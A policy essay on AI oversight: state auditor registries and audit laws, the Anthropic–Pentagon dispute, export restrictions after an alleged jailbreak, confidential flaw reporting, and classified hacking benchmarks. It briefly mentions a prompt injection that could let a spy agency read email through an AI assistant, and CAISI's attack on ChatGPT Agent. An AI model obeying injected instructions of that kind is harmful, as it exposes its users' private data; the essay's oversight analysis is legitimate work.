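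California does not require AI companies to hire an auditor, but from 2029 anyone who sells audits of compliance with state AI law must register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that registered auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a business relationship likely to impair their objectivity. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the registry to open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

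A company's main reason to buy an audit is legal protection, so it will want a favorable one. Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from the company's model, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Lawmakers also dropped a useful safeguard from AB 1405. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law forbids this only while the audit is under way, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

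The registry could become a stronger check if California adds duties for AI companies. Newsom asked for advice by 16 November on placing state-approved auditors inside AI laboratories and on making companies report any loss of control over a model.

Illinois already requires an audit, and the law firm Latham & Watkins finds nothing comparable in California or New York. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other. Accenture might fail that test because it has a joint business group and shared investment with Anthropic. The developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, says the developer must also publish a redacted copy of the report, which would tell outsiders much more.

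TechNet, a technology industry group, complained that the Illinois bill would make private firms reach highly subjective judgments without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work, according to Rewind 93.5. TechNet has a point about standards, but the accord also calls for auditors to make much the same judgments without an agreed standard. Its objection is therefore a better argument for writing standards than for making audits voluntary.

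The Illinois law has two other weaknesses. First, the audit tests compliance with the law's requirements for a safety framework, according to Wilson Sonsini, and each company writes its own framework. A company with an undemanding framework might pass by following it closely. Second, the penalties are small. A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers and a much smaller share for the largest, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide revenue.

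Illinois's law deals with companies that would rather not be audited, and partly with those that would rather not disclose the result. Like the other two arrangements, it lets the company choose its auditor, which gives an advantage to a company seeking approval for a weak safeguard. In a hypothetical case, four qualified auditors each have an independent 20% chance of approving such a safeguard. A company that could sound out all four would have a 59% chance of finding at least one that approved, compared with 20% if the state assigned an auditor at random.

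A state could assign the auditor and pay for the work from a levy on all large developers, so that the auditor would have no client to please. But so few people can evaluate the most advanced models that the state might have to assign somebody less skilled or who recently worked for a competitor.

### When the government puts pressure on a company

The government can also punish or restrict an AI company without any audit law. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon, one of its customers, disagreed over how the military could use Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and fire on targets without human involvement.

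On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of military work and usually applies to firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

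The Pentagon said it had no plans for either use and that a contractor should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Concern about a veto is a fair reason to choose another supplier, since a commander can't depend on a tool whose maker might object halfway through an operation, but it is a weaker reason to discourage other military contractors from dealing with Anthropic.

In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models for 18 days, reportedly because an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 could have helped foreign users with hacking. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. She gives no official reason for that request, but a senior official told reporters at the time that new models could find vulnerabilities on an unprecedented scale.

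The dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use Claude, so it didn't penalise anyone for reporting a flaw. The export controls are more likely to discourage reports. If one jailbreak can interrupt sales abroad, a company has a reason to call the next jailbreak minor, or to tell officials only after fixing it.

So far, at least in public, Anthropic has moved in the other direction. It opened its programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks, signed the accord and said it would take part in Gold Eagle. But outsiders cannot count the flaws that a company decides not to report.

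This pressure also helps explain why critics disagree about how voluntary the June order is. Lennett quotes Senator Bernie Sanders as saying it does "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls its voluntary character a "fiction". Both could be right, because the order doesn't require a company to hand over a model, but a company that refuses still has to deal with officials who control its exports and government contracts.

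One remedy would be a published rule on which flaws can lead to restrictions, how long the restrictions last and how a company can appeal. The AI industry has called for more consistent regulation, according to Gold. But a fixed rule might be too slow or too narrow for an unexpected danger. Officials would therefore want an emergency exception, and they could come to use it routinely.

Another remedy is a confidential reporting system like the one used in aviation. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons with the aviation regulator. The regulator has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except in cases of accidents or crimes. An AI version could receive flaw reports on similar terms and keep them from officials who handle contracts and exports. It would protect AI companies less well than pilots, because there are only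 a few leading developers and a description of the model would often identify its maker. The protection would also have limits, since officials could not reasonably ignore a flaw that put lives in immediate danger.

### Could the government keep a reported flaw?

A company that reports a jailbreak in its own model faces little risk from the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to tell software makers about flaws they don't know of. The risk is greater with flaws that AI models find in other people's software, because the NSA would like to use some of them against foreign targets. The NSA also decides which models the June order covers, and the Treasury consults it on Gold Eagle, Lennett reports.

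A prompt injection could also be valuable to a spy agency, since it might let the agency read a foreign official's email through his AI assistant. CAISI reported its attack on ChatGPT Agent to OpenAI immediately, which is reassuring, but CAISI doesn't collect foreign intelligence.

Congress could require agencies to tell a software maker within a few days about every flaw that arrives through Gold Eagle or that officials find with a borrowed model. An inspector general could check the records. But an agency could avoid the rule by saying it had already found the flaw independently, which AI tools make increasingly plausible. Even with prompt notice, the flaw would remain until it is patched, which may take a long time when maintainers already have more reports than they can handle.

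### What can a classified test tell the public?

The government's classified hacking benchmark may help officials and developers, but it gives everybody else little reason for confidence. The public can't tell whether a model did badly and, if so, whether the developer fixed the problem or officials approved the release anyway. Officials also have a stake in the results, since the administration wants American AI companies to stay ahead of China.

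The government could keep the questions secret and publish scores, as Scale AI does with its chemistry test. But for hacking, a public ranking might show criminals which model to try first. It would be safer to publish how long each review lasted, whether testers found a serious problem and whether the developer changed anything before release. People would still have to trust the government's definition of "serious". A second group of cleared evaluators, working outside the agencies that promote or buy AI, could check that definition, though the government would decide who got clearance.

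### Who is left out

Small developers don't have to pay for Illinois's audits, which is reasonable, but they also have no place in the meetings where the accord's six signatories will set standards. If Congress later turns those standards into law, it may adopt procedures that suit companies with large compliance departments. Some of the state rules will apply to more models over time. All three states with such laws use the same training threshold, and analysts expect about 30 models to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. NIST could publish drafts of the standards for public comment, but that would take longer, and a start-up with ten employees might not have anyone free to read the drafts.

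The early-access framework exempted open-weight projects when officials presented it in August. CAISI could offer these projects a free test before release, when a developer can still remove a dangerous ability, and promise results within two weeks. But CAISI reportedly has only $10 million a year, a developer abroad may not want to give a US agency an early look at its work, and a project that develops its model in public has no private version to submit.

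Foreign governments depend on decisions by American companies and sometimes by the White House, as ENISA found when it waited months for access to Mythos. The US could test a model once and share the results with allies, who would add tests in their own languages and on their own critical systems. This would spare the developer several nearly identical reviews. But the allies would have to trust that the US had left nothing out, and American officials might classify the findings the allies most needed.

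Partner schemes also tend to favour organisations that a company or government already knows. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic gave 150 more organisations access to Mythos in June, but still limited the model to partners it trusted. California's registry lets anyone report an auditor's misconduct, and people who look for jailbreaks probably don't have to register, since the law covers only compliance audits. But unaffiliated researchers still don't get access to restricted models this way. A public fund could pay for their access and legal advice, and choose them by their record of valid flaw reports. Newcomers would still have to build that record on models that anyone can use, and may never get to test the most dangerous ones.
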